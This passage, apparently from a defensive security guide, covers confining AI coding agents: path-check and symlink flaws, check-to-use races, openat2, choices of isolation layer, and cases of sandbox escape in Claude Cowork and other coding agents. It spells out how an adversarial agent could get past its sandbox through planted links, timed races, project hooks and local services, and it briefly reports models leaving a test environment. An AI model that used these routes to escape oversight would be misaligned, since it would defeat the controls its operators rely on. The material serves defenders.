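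Beber reported the flaw in March 2025, and Anthropic released a fix on 1 July. The same flaw then turned up in a memory tool in Anthropic's TypeScript development kit. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34451* (2026), the tool compared path prefixes without the final slash until version 0.81.0 fixed it.

During Beber's tests, the Claude model opened a directory that was not on its permitted list, then reported that this might be a security vulnerability. An adversarial agent could notice this and not report it.

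### Links, and files that don't exist yet

Text checks also can't detect a symbolic link, a small file that contains another path. When a program opens a path that passes through a link, the operating system continues from the path stored in it. If `meetings` is a link to `/notes/project-8`, then `meetings/budget.txt` looks like a file in project 7 but opens project 8's budget. An agent with a shell can create links, and Neil notes that an archive can contain them too.

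Links also make normalisation unreliable. As text, `meetings/../plan.txt` simplifies to `plan.txt`, but a Unix kernel follows the `meetings` link first and then goes to the parent of its target, which here is `/notes`. If the wrapper checks the simplified path but opens the original, the wrapper and the kernel can resolve the path to different files, just as two parsers can read duplicate JSON keys differently.

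The usual remedy is to resolve the path, following every link to find the real location, and then check that location. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a third-party file-system server that checked the path without first resolving links, even though the function that read the file followed them automatically. OSV's *GHSA-j893-m93w-jwjw* (2026) reports the same omission in another server.

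Resolving has its own difficulty, because a tool that creates files receives names of files that don't exist yet. The resolver fails on such a name, and the wrapper has to do something with the error. Anthropic's reference server did roughly this:

```
try:
    real = resolve(path)
    if not inside(real):
        raise AccessDenied
    return real
except Exception:                      # meant for new files
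    if inside(resolve(parent(path))):
        return path
    raise AccessDenied
```

If `path` is a link to a file outside the permitted directories, `resolve` finds the real location and the check correctly raises `AccessDenied`. But the handler written for missing files catches this error too. It checks only the directory that contains the link, which is permitted, and returns the link for the server to open. Beber used this flaw, CVE-2025-53109, to read and write outside the permitted directories, and then to run a program by writing a file that macOS executes when a user logs in.

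None of the server tools Beber lists creates links, and in the demonstration an attacker made the link from a separate account. So an agent with only this server could exploit the prefix flaw by itself, but it could exploit the link flaw only if a suitable link already existed. Many agents also have a shell, which can create links, so the lack of a link-creating tool on the server is a weak safeguard.

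Four published records list version 2025.7.1 as fixed, but they differ on the other fixed version. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) and GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) list 0.6.3, while OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) list 0.6.4.

Catching only the "does not exist" error would repair the handler above, but a wrapper can still handle that error unsafely. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found that most coding agents responded to it by using the original, unresolved path. Suppose `meetings` links to project 8 and the agent asks to create `meetings/new.txt`. Nothing exists at that location, so the resolver fails. The wrapper falls back to `/notes/project-7/meetings/new.txt`, which passes the check because it begins with the allowed directory, and creates the file in project 8. A safer wrapper resolves the closest parent directory that exists, adds the remaining names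 and checks the resulting path. It also has to refuse a link whose target is missing, since writing to such a link creates the target.

### Several names for one file

Suppose the agent may write anywhere in project 7's directory except to `settings.json`. The wrapper compares each name with that string and refuses a match. On Windows, and on a Mac with the usual settings, `Settings.JSON` is the same file. Windows can also give a file a short name for very old programs, such as `SETTIN~1.JSO`. Windows' main file system, NTFS, can store several streams of data in one file, so `settings.json::$DATA` also names the file's ordinary contents. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman found coding agents that overlooked each of these.

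As with commands, odd spellings of a path mostly defeat denylists. A denylist can let through a forbidden file whose path is spelled in an unexpected way, while an allowlist that doesn't recognize a permitted directory only refuses a legitimate request.

A wrapper can avoid the spelling problem by comparing files instead of names. Unix file systems number their files, and two names with the same number on the same device lead to the same file. This doesn't protect a file that doesn't exist yet, and it doesn't stop the agent from moving files or directories. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe macOS sandbox policies that blocked writes to a protected settings file but let the agent rename directories. The agent could write a file with the same name in an unprotected directory, then rename that directory so that the file ended up at the protected path. The developers who wrote the policies had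 assumed that a file's contents change only when somebody writes to it. Files that the agent must not change are safer outside any directory it can write to.

### The gap between the check and the use

A wrapper may do everything so far correctly and still open the wrong file:

```
real = os.path.realpath(path)
if not inside(real):
    raise PermissionError(name)
data = open(real).read()
```

The check and the `open` are separate operations, and the file system can change between them, which creates a check-to-use race. An agent that can run code could leave a program running that repeatedly swaps the directory `meetings` for a link to project 8 and back. If the directory is in place during the check and the link is in place during the `open`, the agent gets the budget.

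A flaw in Anthropic's Python development kit made such a race easier to set up. NVD's *CVE-2026-34452 Detail* explains that one version of the kit's memory tool checked the resolved path but returned the unresolved one, so a local attacker could redirect an existing link after the check. Returning the resolved path, as the code above does, prevents that redirection. But Neil shows that the attacker can still replace an ordinary part of the resolved path with a link before the program opens it.

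Neil also describes a race within a single lookup. While the system is following `a/b/c/../../plan.txt`, the attacker moves `c` up one level, so the two `..` segments lead one directory higher than they otherwise would.

The window for a race is often very short, and it is tempting to dismiss the risk for that reason. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

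1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. At one call a second, 300 attempts take five minutes. For any small chance *p*, reaching 95% takes about 3/*p* attempts, so a race that works once in 10,000 tries needs about 30,000 calls, or a little over eight hours at that rate.

The attempts are only approximately independent, since an agent that sees the result of each one can adjust its timing to improve its chances. Monitoring is of limited help because many failed attempts return an ordinary file from project 7 and look like normal work.

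### Two tools that are safe only apart

MITRE's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) records a flaw in Claude Code that let an agent combine two components to write to arbitrary locations without the user being asked to confirm. Sandboxed commands couldn't write outside the project, but they could create links to places outside it. The main program ran outside the sandbox and couldn't write outside the project on its own, but it followed those links. Version 2.1.64 fixed the flaw.

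Ashkenazi and Tsukerman describe the same pattern and remark that following links wasn't a security issue before these products had sandboxes. Without a sandbox, a command could already write wherever the main program could, so a link gave the agent no extra access. The sandbox gave commands fewer rights than the file tools, which made the file tools deputies in Hardy's sense.

The file tool was insecure even before it was combined with the sandbox, because it followed hostile links out of the directory. The limit its developers intended has to hold in every state that the agent's earlier calls can produce, including one where the directory contains such a link. Testing each tool in a clean directory would not have revealed this flaw.

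Links can also change what the sandbox permits. Some coding agents build a new sandbox policy before each command and resolve the permitted paths each time. In one case that Ashkenazi and Tsukerman present, the agent could put a link to the top of the file system at a path meant for a temporary directory, and the next policy permitted writing almost everywhere. The developers had assumed that the path would always refer to the same directory. A harness can ensure this by resolving such paths once, before the agent starts, and by preventing the agent from changing their parent directories.

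Separate tool servers combine in the same way. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* reports that flaws in Anthropic's reference Git server allowed code execution when the agent also had the file-system server.

### Checking and opening in one operation

All the checks above fail because the wrapper checks a name, and the kernel later looks it up separately. The fix is to have the kernel apply the restriction during the lookup.

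The wrapper first opens the permitted directory and keeps the handle, a reference to the directory itself that doesn't depend on its name. Opening files relative to a handle isn't enough. As Go's developers noted in a design proposal, the standard Unix call for this, `openat`, still accepts absolute paths, `..` segments and links that lead outside. Linux 5.6 added `openat2`, which can refuse them:

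```
struct open_how how = {
    .flags = O_RDONLY,
    .resolve = RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS
             | RESOLVE_NO_XDEV };
int file = syscall(SYS_openat2, project_7, name, &how, sizeof(how));
```

Here `project_7` is the handle. Under `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any step of the lookup leaves the directory, whether through an absolute path, a link or a `..`. The Linux manual page *openat2(2)* also covers the race in which somebody moves a directory during the lookup. If the kernel can't verify that a `..` stayed inside, it returns an error, and the wrapper may retry. Retrying doesn't help the agent escape, because each attempt either opens a file beneath the directory or fails. In the formula above, *p* is now zero for this kind of escape.

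A successful call returns a descriptor, a handle for the open file. The wrapper reads through the descriptor and never looks up the name again. This is close to the capabilities Hardy recommended.

`openat2` only opens files, so other operations need extra steps. To delete `meetings/may.txt`, for instance, a wrapper can open the `meetings` directory under the same restriction and then delete `may.txt` relative to that handle.

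Go 1.24 offers a more convenient version in `os.OpenRoot`, which opens a directory and returns an `os.Root` with methods for reading, writing and deleting files inside it. Links that stay inside the directory still work. The protection depends on the platform. Neil warns that races remain possible when Go code runs on JavaScript's file functions, which have no equivalent of `openat`. `OpenRoot` also follows links in the name of the directory it opens, as documented in its source code (Go, 2024), so the harness should call it before the agent can replace that directory.

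The library has also had bugs. In July, Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026) described how `os.Root` on Unix followed a link out of the directory if the link came last in the path and had a slash after it. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-39822*, this happened because the option that tells `openat` not to follow links doesn't cover a path with a final slash. In April, OSV's *GO-2026-4864* (2026) reported a race in the method that changes a file's permissions. The library had set an option telling Linux not to follow links, but the system call silently ignored it. In March, Go (2026) disclosed a race in directory listings that revealed the size and dates of files outside the directory, but not their contents.

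`os.Root` is still a better choice than a handwritten check, despite having three flaws in about four months. Two of the three required an attacker to win a race, and one of those exposed only metadata. Each fix also reaches every program that uses the library, once the program's developers rebuild it with the new version. Handwritten checks have to be fixed one server at a time, and reports of flaws in them continue. For example, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7400* (2026) describes a flaw in the function that decides which paths are allowed in another file-system server.

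A team can also run the file tool in a sandbox where `/notes/project-7` is the only project directory mounted, meaning attached to the sandbox's file system. A link to `/notes/project-8` then fails, and a mistake in the wrapper's path code can't expose project 8, because no path in the sandbox reaches it. This also works for tools whose source code the team can't change. `openat2` is still useful inside the sandbox because it keeps the agent away from the wrapper's own program and settings, which are also there.

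### What the agent can still reach

Operators sometimes mount another directory inside the permitted one, such as a template library shared by all projects. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` lets the agent enter the mounted directory because the path stays inside the project. Adding `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV`, as in the code above, prevents this. `os.Root` has no such option. Neil explains that `os.Root` defends against things ordinary users can create, such as links, but not against mounts, which normally require administrator rights.

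The Linux `/proc` directory, which holds information about running processes, contains special links that can refer to objects outside a container. The manual page advises callers to block these links explicitly with `RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS` instead of relying on the other flags.

Hard links are harder to exclude. A hard link is a second name for the same file, so it contains no path that the kernel could refuse to follow. If a file in project 7 is also linked in project 8, both `openat2` and `os.Root` treat it as an ordinary file inside the directory. An agent confined to a single mounted directory can't create a hard link to an outside file, because it can't name the file, but such links may already exist. Some package managers save disk space by linking every project's copy of a library to one shared file, so an agent that edits the file in place can change the code that other projects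 run. The wrapper can check the link count on the open descriptor and refuse to write to a file with more than one name, or the operator can give the agent separate copies.

None of these repairs distinguishes between files within the directory. The agent can read any database password saved in project 7's notes, so passwords belong somewhere else. If the directory contains configuration that other programs execute, the agent may be able to change what they run. For files that the agent has to read but must not change, the operator can mount a read-only copy in a separate directory and give the wrapper a second handle that it uses only for reading.

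## Choosing an isolation layer for code the agent runs

The file wrapper checks only the files that it opens itself. If the agent for project 7 also has a `run_tests` tool, it can write a test that opens project 8's budget directly. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI red team, gives this kind of gap as the reason to enforce limits in the operating system.

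A program has to request that the kernel, the core of the operating system, open a file or send a packet. These requests are called system calls. Some isolation layers make the host's kernel refuse more of them, while others send them to a different kernel. This choice largely determines how much code has to be trusted for the isolation to hold.

### Process sandboxes

The lightest layer restricts one program and everything it starts. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, lets a process permanently give up some of its own access. The wrapper for `run_tests` could run the tests through a small launcher that first gives up all access except reading and writing under `/notes/project-7` and running programs from `/usr`. If a test then tries to read project 8's budget, the kernel returns an error because no rule permits it. Neither the tests nor any program they start can undo the restriction.

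Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS and takes its rules from a text profile. Bubblewrap, a Linux program, builds a view of the file system that contains only the directories its caller lists. A test that looks for project 8 in that view finds no such directory.

These sandboxes add very little delay, and most software runs in them unchanged. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, adding the sandboxes reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside them rarely need approval. That figure measures convenience, not how hard the sandbox is to escape.

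The weakness of all three is that the host's kernel enforces them. The agent's code makes system calls to the same kernel that protects the rest of the machine, so an exploitable flaw in the parts of the kernel that the code can reach can defeat the sandbox.

### Containers

Docker and similar tools combine four features of the Linux kernel:

- Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the system, with separate files, process lists and network connections.
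- Control groups cap the group's memory, processor time and number of processes, so a runaway test can't stall the host.
- Capabilities divide the administrator's power into about forty rights, such as changing network settings or attaching file systems. (They are unrelated to the capabilities that Hardy recommended.) A container can run with few of them or none.
- A seccomp filter refuses system calls by their number and simple arguments. It can't judge a file name, because it receives only the name's address in memory.

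These features depend on one another. BoxLite, a service that runs containers inside small virtual machines, mounted some directories as read-only but left the containers' capabilities unrestricted. Code in a container could therefore remount such a directory as writable, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-46695* (2026). BoxLite version 0.9.0 fixed this.

According to Docker's documentation, the default seccomp filter blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls. The filter is only moderately restrictive so that most software keeps working, which means the agent's code can still reach most of the kernel's functions.

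A container's trusted base also includes the runtime, a program that sets up the container and usually has administrator rights. Prediction Guard, a company that sells AI infrastructure, lists two flaws in runc, the most widely used runtime. The 2019 flaw let code in a container overwrite the host's copy of runc. In the 2024 flaw, runc left a handle to a host directory open when it started a container, and an open handle works even if the container's file-system view leaves that directory out. The fix is to close every such handle before the container's program starts.

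### A kernel in user space

gVisor, developed at Google, puts a second kernel between the agent's code and the host. It intercepts each system call and passes it to a program called the Sentry, which reimplements much of Linux in the Go language. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process, and a seccomp filter limits it to several dozen kinds of host system call. A kernel flaw that the agent could trigger directly from a container is often out of reach here, because the Sentry never makes the necessary call. To take over the host, the agent would normally have to gain control of the Sentry and then find a flaw in the small part of the host kernel that the Sentry uses.

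gVisor reduces speed and compatibility. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin measured it in 2019 and found simple system calls 2.2 times slower and opening a file 216 times slower. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so the second figure is probably much too high now. The slowdown still mainly affects programs that open many small files, as test suites often do. A program can also fail if it uses a Linux feature that the Sentry lacks.

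Anthropic uses gVisor to isolate the code Claude runs on claude.ai. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to sandboxes that share the host's kernel directly, but warns that its guarantees may be weaker than those of a virtual machine.

### Virtual machines, small and large

A virtual machine uses the processor's virtualisation support to run a complete guest system with its own kernel and memory. When the test opens a file, the guest kernel handles the request. The guest communicates with the host mainly through emulated devices, such as a disk and a network card that exist only in software.

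On Linux, KVM, which is part of the host kernel, manages the guest's processor and memory, while an ordinary program such as QEMU or Firecracker provides the devices. The trusted base is therefore KVM, the device program and whatever parts of the host kernel those two expose to the guest. QEMU can emulate a wide range of hardware, including old floppy-disk controllers. Amazon built Firecracker to run many customers' short programs on one machine and included only a few simple devices. A virtual machine with such a small set of devices is called a microVM.

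Firecracker's developers reported in 2020 that it had about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million for QEMU. The comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because an operator can build QEMU without most of its devices. Firecracker is also written in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors behind past escapes. Its developers reported that a microVM starts in at most 125 milliseconds and has a memory overhead below 5 megabytes, which removes the usual objection to starting a new one for each task. Firecracker supports less hardware than QEMU, so a task that needs a graphics processor or an unusual device may require QEMU.

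NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time an agent spends waiting for its language model. That is true of delay on a server, but people notice other effects on a laptop. Willison (2026), in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg*, quotes an Anthropic engineer as saying that users of Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, disliked how its local virtual machine affected their disk space, battery and performance.

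Anthropic ran into two more problems with isolation in Cowork. The agent's loop originally ran inside the virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop to the host and left only code execution inside the virtual machine. The isolation also meant that companies' own security software could detect that a virtual machine was running but not what happened in it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards, though Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

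### Wrong settings, old flaws and unknown ones

Any of these layers can fail if it is misconfigured, even if its code has no flaws. Developers sometimes run a Docker container in privileged mode because a tool won't work without it, but this gives the container nearly all capabilities and access to the host's devices. They may also attach the host's whole disk to avoid listing the directories a task needs. If they leave the container service reachable from inside the container, as in the o1 exercise, the agent can use it to start a new container with the host's disk attached.

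A smaller trusted base doesn't fix such settings. If an operator attaches the host's disk to a microVM, Firecracker gives the guest access to the files. The fix is a launcher that accepts only a short list of settings, plus a test that runs inside the sandbox and tries to reach things it shouldn't. Anthropic advises Cowork administrators to list the folders people work in rather than the home folder, which holds login keys and shell startup scripts. Making the home folder read-only would still let code in the sandbox read the keys.

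Virtual machines need patches too. OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) describes a flaw in Kata Containers, which wraps each container in a lightweight virtual machine. An attacker with administrator (root) access in the guest could become root on the host through one version of the software that shares files between them. Kata Containers 3.31.0 fixed the flaw. Operators often update the host but forget the guest's kernel, which came with an image built months ago. The agent can read public advisories, so it may have the details of a flaw before the operator installs the fix.

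Patches and settings checks don't help against a flaw that only the attacker knows about. Anthropic recounts, in a review of its own tests, that OpenAI's models left an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the July 2026 incident that ended in the breach of Hugging Face. Defenders can't remove such a flaw, but they can reduce the amount of code in which an agent might find one.

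The operator can also expose less of the kernel without changing the isolation layer, by tightening the seccomp filter, preventing the kernel from loading extra modules on request, and turning off unprivileged user namespaces. These namespaces let an ordinary user create a private environment and act as its administrator. The user's new powers apply only there, but they give access to complicated kernel code that everyone on the machine shares and that ordinary users otherwise can't reach. Bubblewrap often needs user namespaces to build its sandbox, so turning them off everywhere can disable that protection. To avoid this conflict, Bubblewrap has an option that blocks further user namespaces once the sandbox exists.

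If the agent needs all the remaining kernel functions to do its work, these steps can't reduce the risk any further. Only a layer with a smaller trusted base reduces the risk from unknown flaws in those functions.

### What happens to requests nobody thought of

A sandbox policy also has to settle what to do with requests that its author didn't mention. Here are two simplified Seatbelt profiles for the agent on project 7:

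```
(allow default)
(deny file-read* (subpath "/notes/project-8"))
```

```
(deny default)
(allow file-read* (subpath "/notes/project-7"))
```

The allow-by-default and deny-by-default profiles both keep the agent out of project 8. When the company starts project 9, only the deny-by-default profile keeps the agent out of the new files. That profile needs more lines to work, because even a simple program has to read its libraries. Developers usually find out which lines they need by running the program and seeing what breaks.

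The kernel also changes. In 2019, Linux added io_uring, which lets a program queue file and network operations for the kernel to carry out. A seccomp filter doesn't examine the queued operations. A denylist written in 2018 doesn't include io_uring, so a program can use it to perform operations that the filter was supposed to block, while an allowlist from the same year blocks io_uring itself.

A stricter system call filter can break legitimate software. A newer version of the standard C library on Linux began using a new system call to start threads, and it fell back to the older call only if the kernel reported that the new one didn't exist. Some container filters refused the new call with a "not permitted" error, so programs failed. Returning the "doesn't exist" error instead fixes this while still blocking the new call.

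Landlock falls between the two. A program declares which kinds of access to control, and Landlock blocks those unless a rule allows them, but it doesn't restrict undeclared kinds. Early versions couldn't restrict truncation (cutting a file short), so a sandboxed program that Landlock barred from writing to a file could still empty it if the file's ordinary permissions allowed that. Newer kernels let the launcher declare truncation too, so the operator has to check what the installed kernel supports.

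Claude Code's sandbox mixes the two defaults. It allows reads, restricts writes to the workspace and denies network access by default. On a machine that holds every project's notes, the read rule would expose project 8's budget. NVIDIA recommends blocking reads outside the workspace as well, except for those a task strictly needs. Its policy has four tiers:

1. A company-wide denylist protects the most sensitive files, and no user can override it.
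2. The agent may read and write in its workspace, apart from configuration files.
3. A few named exceptions cover files that particular tasks need.
4. The sandbox denies everything else unless a person approves that specific action.

The denylist is useful even in a policy that ends by denying everything, because it blocks access to the company's login keys even if a tired user approves the request. NVIDIA also opposes remembering approvals. If approvals were remembered, a person who let the agent edit a shell's start-up file once, for a good reason, would have approved every later edit.

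### Two barriers and one cause

If one layer can fail, it seems natural to add another. How much this helps depends on whether the same event can defeat both.

Suppose that an agent has a 10% chance of getting through each of two barriers. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01

or 1%. Now suppose that some shared cause defeats both barriers with a probability of 5%. The chance that both fail is then at least 5%, however good the barriers are otherwise.

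The exact figure is only slightly higher. Let *r* be the chance that a barrier fails when the shared cause is absent. Each barrier still fails 10% of the time overall, so

0.05 + 0.95*r* = 0.10

which gives *r* ≈ 0.053. If the remaining failures are independent, both barriers fail with probability

0.05 + 0.95*r*² ≈ 0.053

A third barrier with the same weakness lowers this only to about 5.0%, while one that fails 10% of the time for unrelated reasons lowers it to about 0.5%.

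The numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for a real system, but a shared kernel is a real example of this kind of cause. One kernel enforces namespaces, capabilities, seccomp and Landlock, so an agent that can run its own code in the kernel can turn off all four. Their failure rates therefore can't be multiplied as if they were independent. The four barriers are still worth having, since a filter may block the only route to a kernel flaw, and a dropped capability may make a configuration mistake harmless.

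### Claude Cowork's local virtual machine

A case from July 2026 shows how a virtual machine can lose its advantage in this way. On a Mac, the local version of Cowork runs the agent's commands in a Linux virtual machine built on Apple's virtualisation software. Each session has its own unprivileged user and a seccomp filter. The person using Cowork connects a folder, and the agent works on the files in it.

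According to Anthropic's account of the design, only the chosen workspace and a settings folder were attached, and nothing else on the host was visible. Anthropic wrote that the architecture was meant to hold even if Claude behaved in misaligned ways, so that the agent could damage only the workspace until the user added connectors.

In The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026), Oren Yomtov of Accomplish AI explains that the host shared its entire file system with the virtual machine, with read and write access, at a location that only the guest's root user could open. His team connected a folder to a new session and sent one short message. The agent became root in the guest, then read and wrote files across the Mac with the logged-in user's rights, and no permission prompt appeared. The researchers set out to demonstrate an escape, so the result shows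 what the agent's code could reach but doesn't measure how often an agent would try.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. As Anthropic had written, an ordinary user in the guest could not see anything outside the connected folders. But only the guest kernel hid the rest of the disk. Anthropic said that two of the six isolation mechanisms it counted in Cowork's virtual machine would survive if the agent became root in the guest. If the researchers are right, the limit on which files the agent could reach was not one of those two.

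The agent became root through a flaw in the guest kernel's code for editing network packets. An ordinary user shouldn't be able to reach that code, but the guest was wrongly set to allow unprivileged user namespaces, which exposed it. SC Media UK's *AI agent escapes VM sandbox via Linux zero-day vulnerability* calls the flaw a zero-day, meaning one that was previously unknown, but also reports that the kernel's developers had fixed it in mid-June. The flaw was therefore already known when Accomplish AI published its findings, which the security company SOCRadar dates to 23 July.

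Either repair would have stopped the demonstration, but restricting what the host shares protects against more than patching the guest kernel does. A patched kernel is safe only until somebody finds the next flaw. Yomtov argues that this part of Linux regularly produces similar flaws, and that a defender who relies on patching is "structurally one bug behind, all the time." If the host had shared only the connected folder, root in the guest would have given the agent very little. To reach the rest of the disk, it would have needed a second flaw, in the hypervisor or the file-sharing software, as well as the bug in the guest's network code. Kata's flaw shows that such flaws exist.

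Accomplish AI recommends sharing only connected folders, or at least attaching the disk read-only. Read-only access is a much weaker protection, because the agent could still have read login keys and cloud credentials. Accomplish AI also suggests disabling unprivileged user namespaces, tightening the seccomp filter, stopping automatic module loading, and preventing the root service that shares the folders from running files a session user could have changed.

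Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix. According to SOCRadar, the researchers said Anthropic regarded the recommended hardening as defence in depth, meaning extra protection behind a barrier that already works. That is hard to accept for the shared disk. Anthropic had designed the virtual machine to contain a misbehaving agent, and such an agent can repeatedly run exploits against the guest kernel. Limits on what the host shares should still have contained the agent when the guest kernel failed. SOCRadar found no confirmed attack using the flaw outside the researchers' own test.

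Anthropic's reply to an earlier report on Cowork was more persuasive. The security company Armadin described a way to run commands as root in the Windows version's sandbox, escape it and remove its network limits. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) reports Anthropic's objection that the attacker must already be running code on the host. Such an attacker can often reach the user's files without going through Cowork. The objection doesn't apply to the Mac case, where the attack began inside the virtual machine with the agent's own commands.

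The Mac case also qualifies a lesson Anthropic drew from its own incidents, in which standard components such as hypervisors held and custom ones failed. Here the guest's Linux kernel failed, although it is a thoroughly standard component. Cowork's own sharing arrangement then gave the compromised guest access to the host.

Cowork now runs its virtual machine in the cloud by default, which removes the shared disk. Felix Rieseberg, the engineer Willison quotes, says the reason was convenience, since work can now continue after the user closes the laptop. Each session gets its own sandbox, and the desktop app fetches any files the agent needs from the user's computer. A compromised guest kernel therefore exposes the cloud sandbox rather than the Mac's disk. But the desktop app now accesses the user's files on the agent's behalf, so it needs the path checks from the previous section. According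 to The Hacker News, people who choose to run Cowork locally are still exposed.

### A container inside a virtual machine

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August, after several incidents in which agents had acted without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC urges organisations to use sandboxing, human oversight and tightly controlled access. SC Media UK's *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents* adds that it recommends secure sandboxes with restricted access to resources for higher-risk uses. NVIDIA is more specific about the layer and recommends virtualisation, which gives the agent's code a kernel separate from the host's. It recommends this but requires limits on network access, on writing outside the workspace and on changing configuration files. That order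 makes sense, because a virtual machine provides little isolation if its network is open and the host's disk is attached.

An agent that runs arbitrary code on a machine with anything valuable on it should be isolated by at least a hypervisor, with a container inside the guest. Suppose a `run_tests` session for project 7 gets a microVM that contains only that project's files. The tests run in a container there, as an unprivileged user with no capabilities and a deny-by-default filter. An agent that breaks out of the container gains control of the guest kernel, but the guest holds only project 7's files. To reach project 8, the agent then has to find a flaw in KVM or in Firecracker's few devices. If the flaw is in Firecracker, a seccomp filter on the host still limits what the compromised process can do.

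These barriers are more independent than the four features of a container, but not completely independent. The host and guest may both run Linux with the same flaw, but code in the guest can't make system calls directly to the host kernel, so it usually can't trigger the flaw there. A processor flaw could affect both layers, as could a mistake in a template used to configure both.

Some cloud servers can't run virtual machines because they are virtual machines themselves and their provider doesn't allow nesting. gVisor works on these servers and is a reasonable substitute. A process sandbox may be enough if the agent would gain little by escaping.

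The file-sharing software deserves particular suspicion because both Kata's flaw and the Cowork case involved it. `run_tests` doesn't need a live connection to the host's files. The harness can copy project 7's files into the microVM before the tests, copy the results out afterwards and then destroy the microVM. For a large project, this takes longer than sharing the files, and a person can't watch the files change as the agent works. The host also has to treat the returned files as untrusted, because they may include a link to project 8 or a configuration file that some program outside the sandbox will run.

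## Securing what the agent can influence outside the sandbox

Suppose the `run_tests` microVM sends back files that include a settings file for the team's code editor. Whenever somebody opens project 7, the editor reads this file and runs the set-up command in it. The agent has changed that command. It wrote only where the sandbox's policy allowed, and the harness has since destroyed the microVM. But when a colleague opens the project, the editor runs the agent's command with the colleague's rights, which include access to project 8.

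No isolation layer failed here. Programs outside the sandbox each use their own permissions to read the agent's files, answer its requests and carry its traffic, which makes them deputies in Hardy's sense.

### Project files that other programs run

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes seven ways past the sandboxes and command checks of four coding agents: Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. The table gives the assumption behind each flaw and the vendor's response as of 20 July 2026.

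| Product | Assumption that failed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python interpreter in a project is the one the user installed | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git keeps its metadata in a directory called `.git` | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The user wrote the project's hook settings | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The user wrote the project's task settings | Downgraded |
| Antigravity | A list of forbidden operations covers every dangerous one on macOS | Downgraded |
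| Codex | The command `git show` only reads | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | A sandboxed agent can't get work done by the container service outside | Fixed |

The researchers work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors developers' computers for this pattern, so the company benefits if buyers think sandboxes are not enough. But the vendors fixed five of the seven flaws, and Google classed the other two as valid vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that the findings are real.

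Cohen and colleagues sort the seven findings into four failure modes. Earlier sections covered two of them, a sandbox profile that allows by default (Antigravity) and an allowlist of command names (Codex). Another is a privileged local service, as in the container finding. The last, project settings that work as code, accounts for four of the findings.

Python projects often keep their own interpreter in a directory called a virtual environment. When Cursor's Python extension searched for interpreters, it ran the ones it found, and it did so outside the sandbox. An agent could therefore run its own code outside the sandbox by altering an interpreter.

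Hooks and tasks are commands that a development tool runs automatically at set moments. Cursor and Antigravity read these commands from files the agent could write. Git's settings can also name a helper program for Git to run, as the earlier case of Codex's status check showed. Cursor's sandbox protected Git's metadata by its path, but Git can keep that metadata in a directory with a different name.

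Projects have contained such settings for years, and developers assumed that people had written and reviewed them. That assumption no longer holds when an agent can write anywhere in the project.

Google downgraded the two Antigravity findings because it considered them difficult to exploit. An attacker would have to trick the user, or get the user to trust a repository that contains planted instructions. Google didn't patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, which cites the news site Neowin. Google's reasoning makes some sense as an estimate of how often outsiders will attack ordinary users, although developers often open unfamiliar repositories. It doesn't apply to an adversarial agent, which is already inside the sandbox and doesn't need anyone to plant instructions.

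The best fix is to run the helper under the agent's own policy. If the Python extension starts interpreters inside the agent's sandbox, an altered interpreter can't do anything the agent couldn't already do. The developer also doesn't need to know in advance which files are dangerous.

Some helpers have to run outside the sandbox, for instance because they use the developer's login. The operator can keep these helpers' settings outside the directory the agent can write to, or mount them read-only. For Git, the harness can store the metadata elsewhere and make the commits itself. Blocking writes to a list of well-known names is weaker, as the `.git` case shows.

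Some tasks require the agent to change a hook or a build setting. Cohen and colleagues recommend explicit approval for such changes, which is reasonable if they are rare enough for the person to read each one. They also recommend recording whether the user, the repository or the agent created each file, and Pillar's own product does something similar. Such a record helps an investigator afterwards, but it doesn't prevent execution unless a program checks it before the file runs.

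### Local services with more privilege than the agent

Docker's container service runs in the background, usually with administrator rights. It takes requests through a socket, a connection point open to programs on the same machine. Cohen and colleagues found that agents in Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI could reach this service despite their sandboxes. As with the exposed service in the o1 exercise, the agent could have it start a container that did what the agent couldn't. The request was well formed, and the service worked as designed. Its developers had assumed that anyone who could open the socket was entitled to full use of the service.

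On Linux, a program in a sandbox with no network connection may still reach a local socket, because it can find the socket by its path in the file system. To prevent this, the operator has to leave the socket out of the sandbox's view of the file system or block access to it in the policy.

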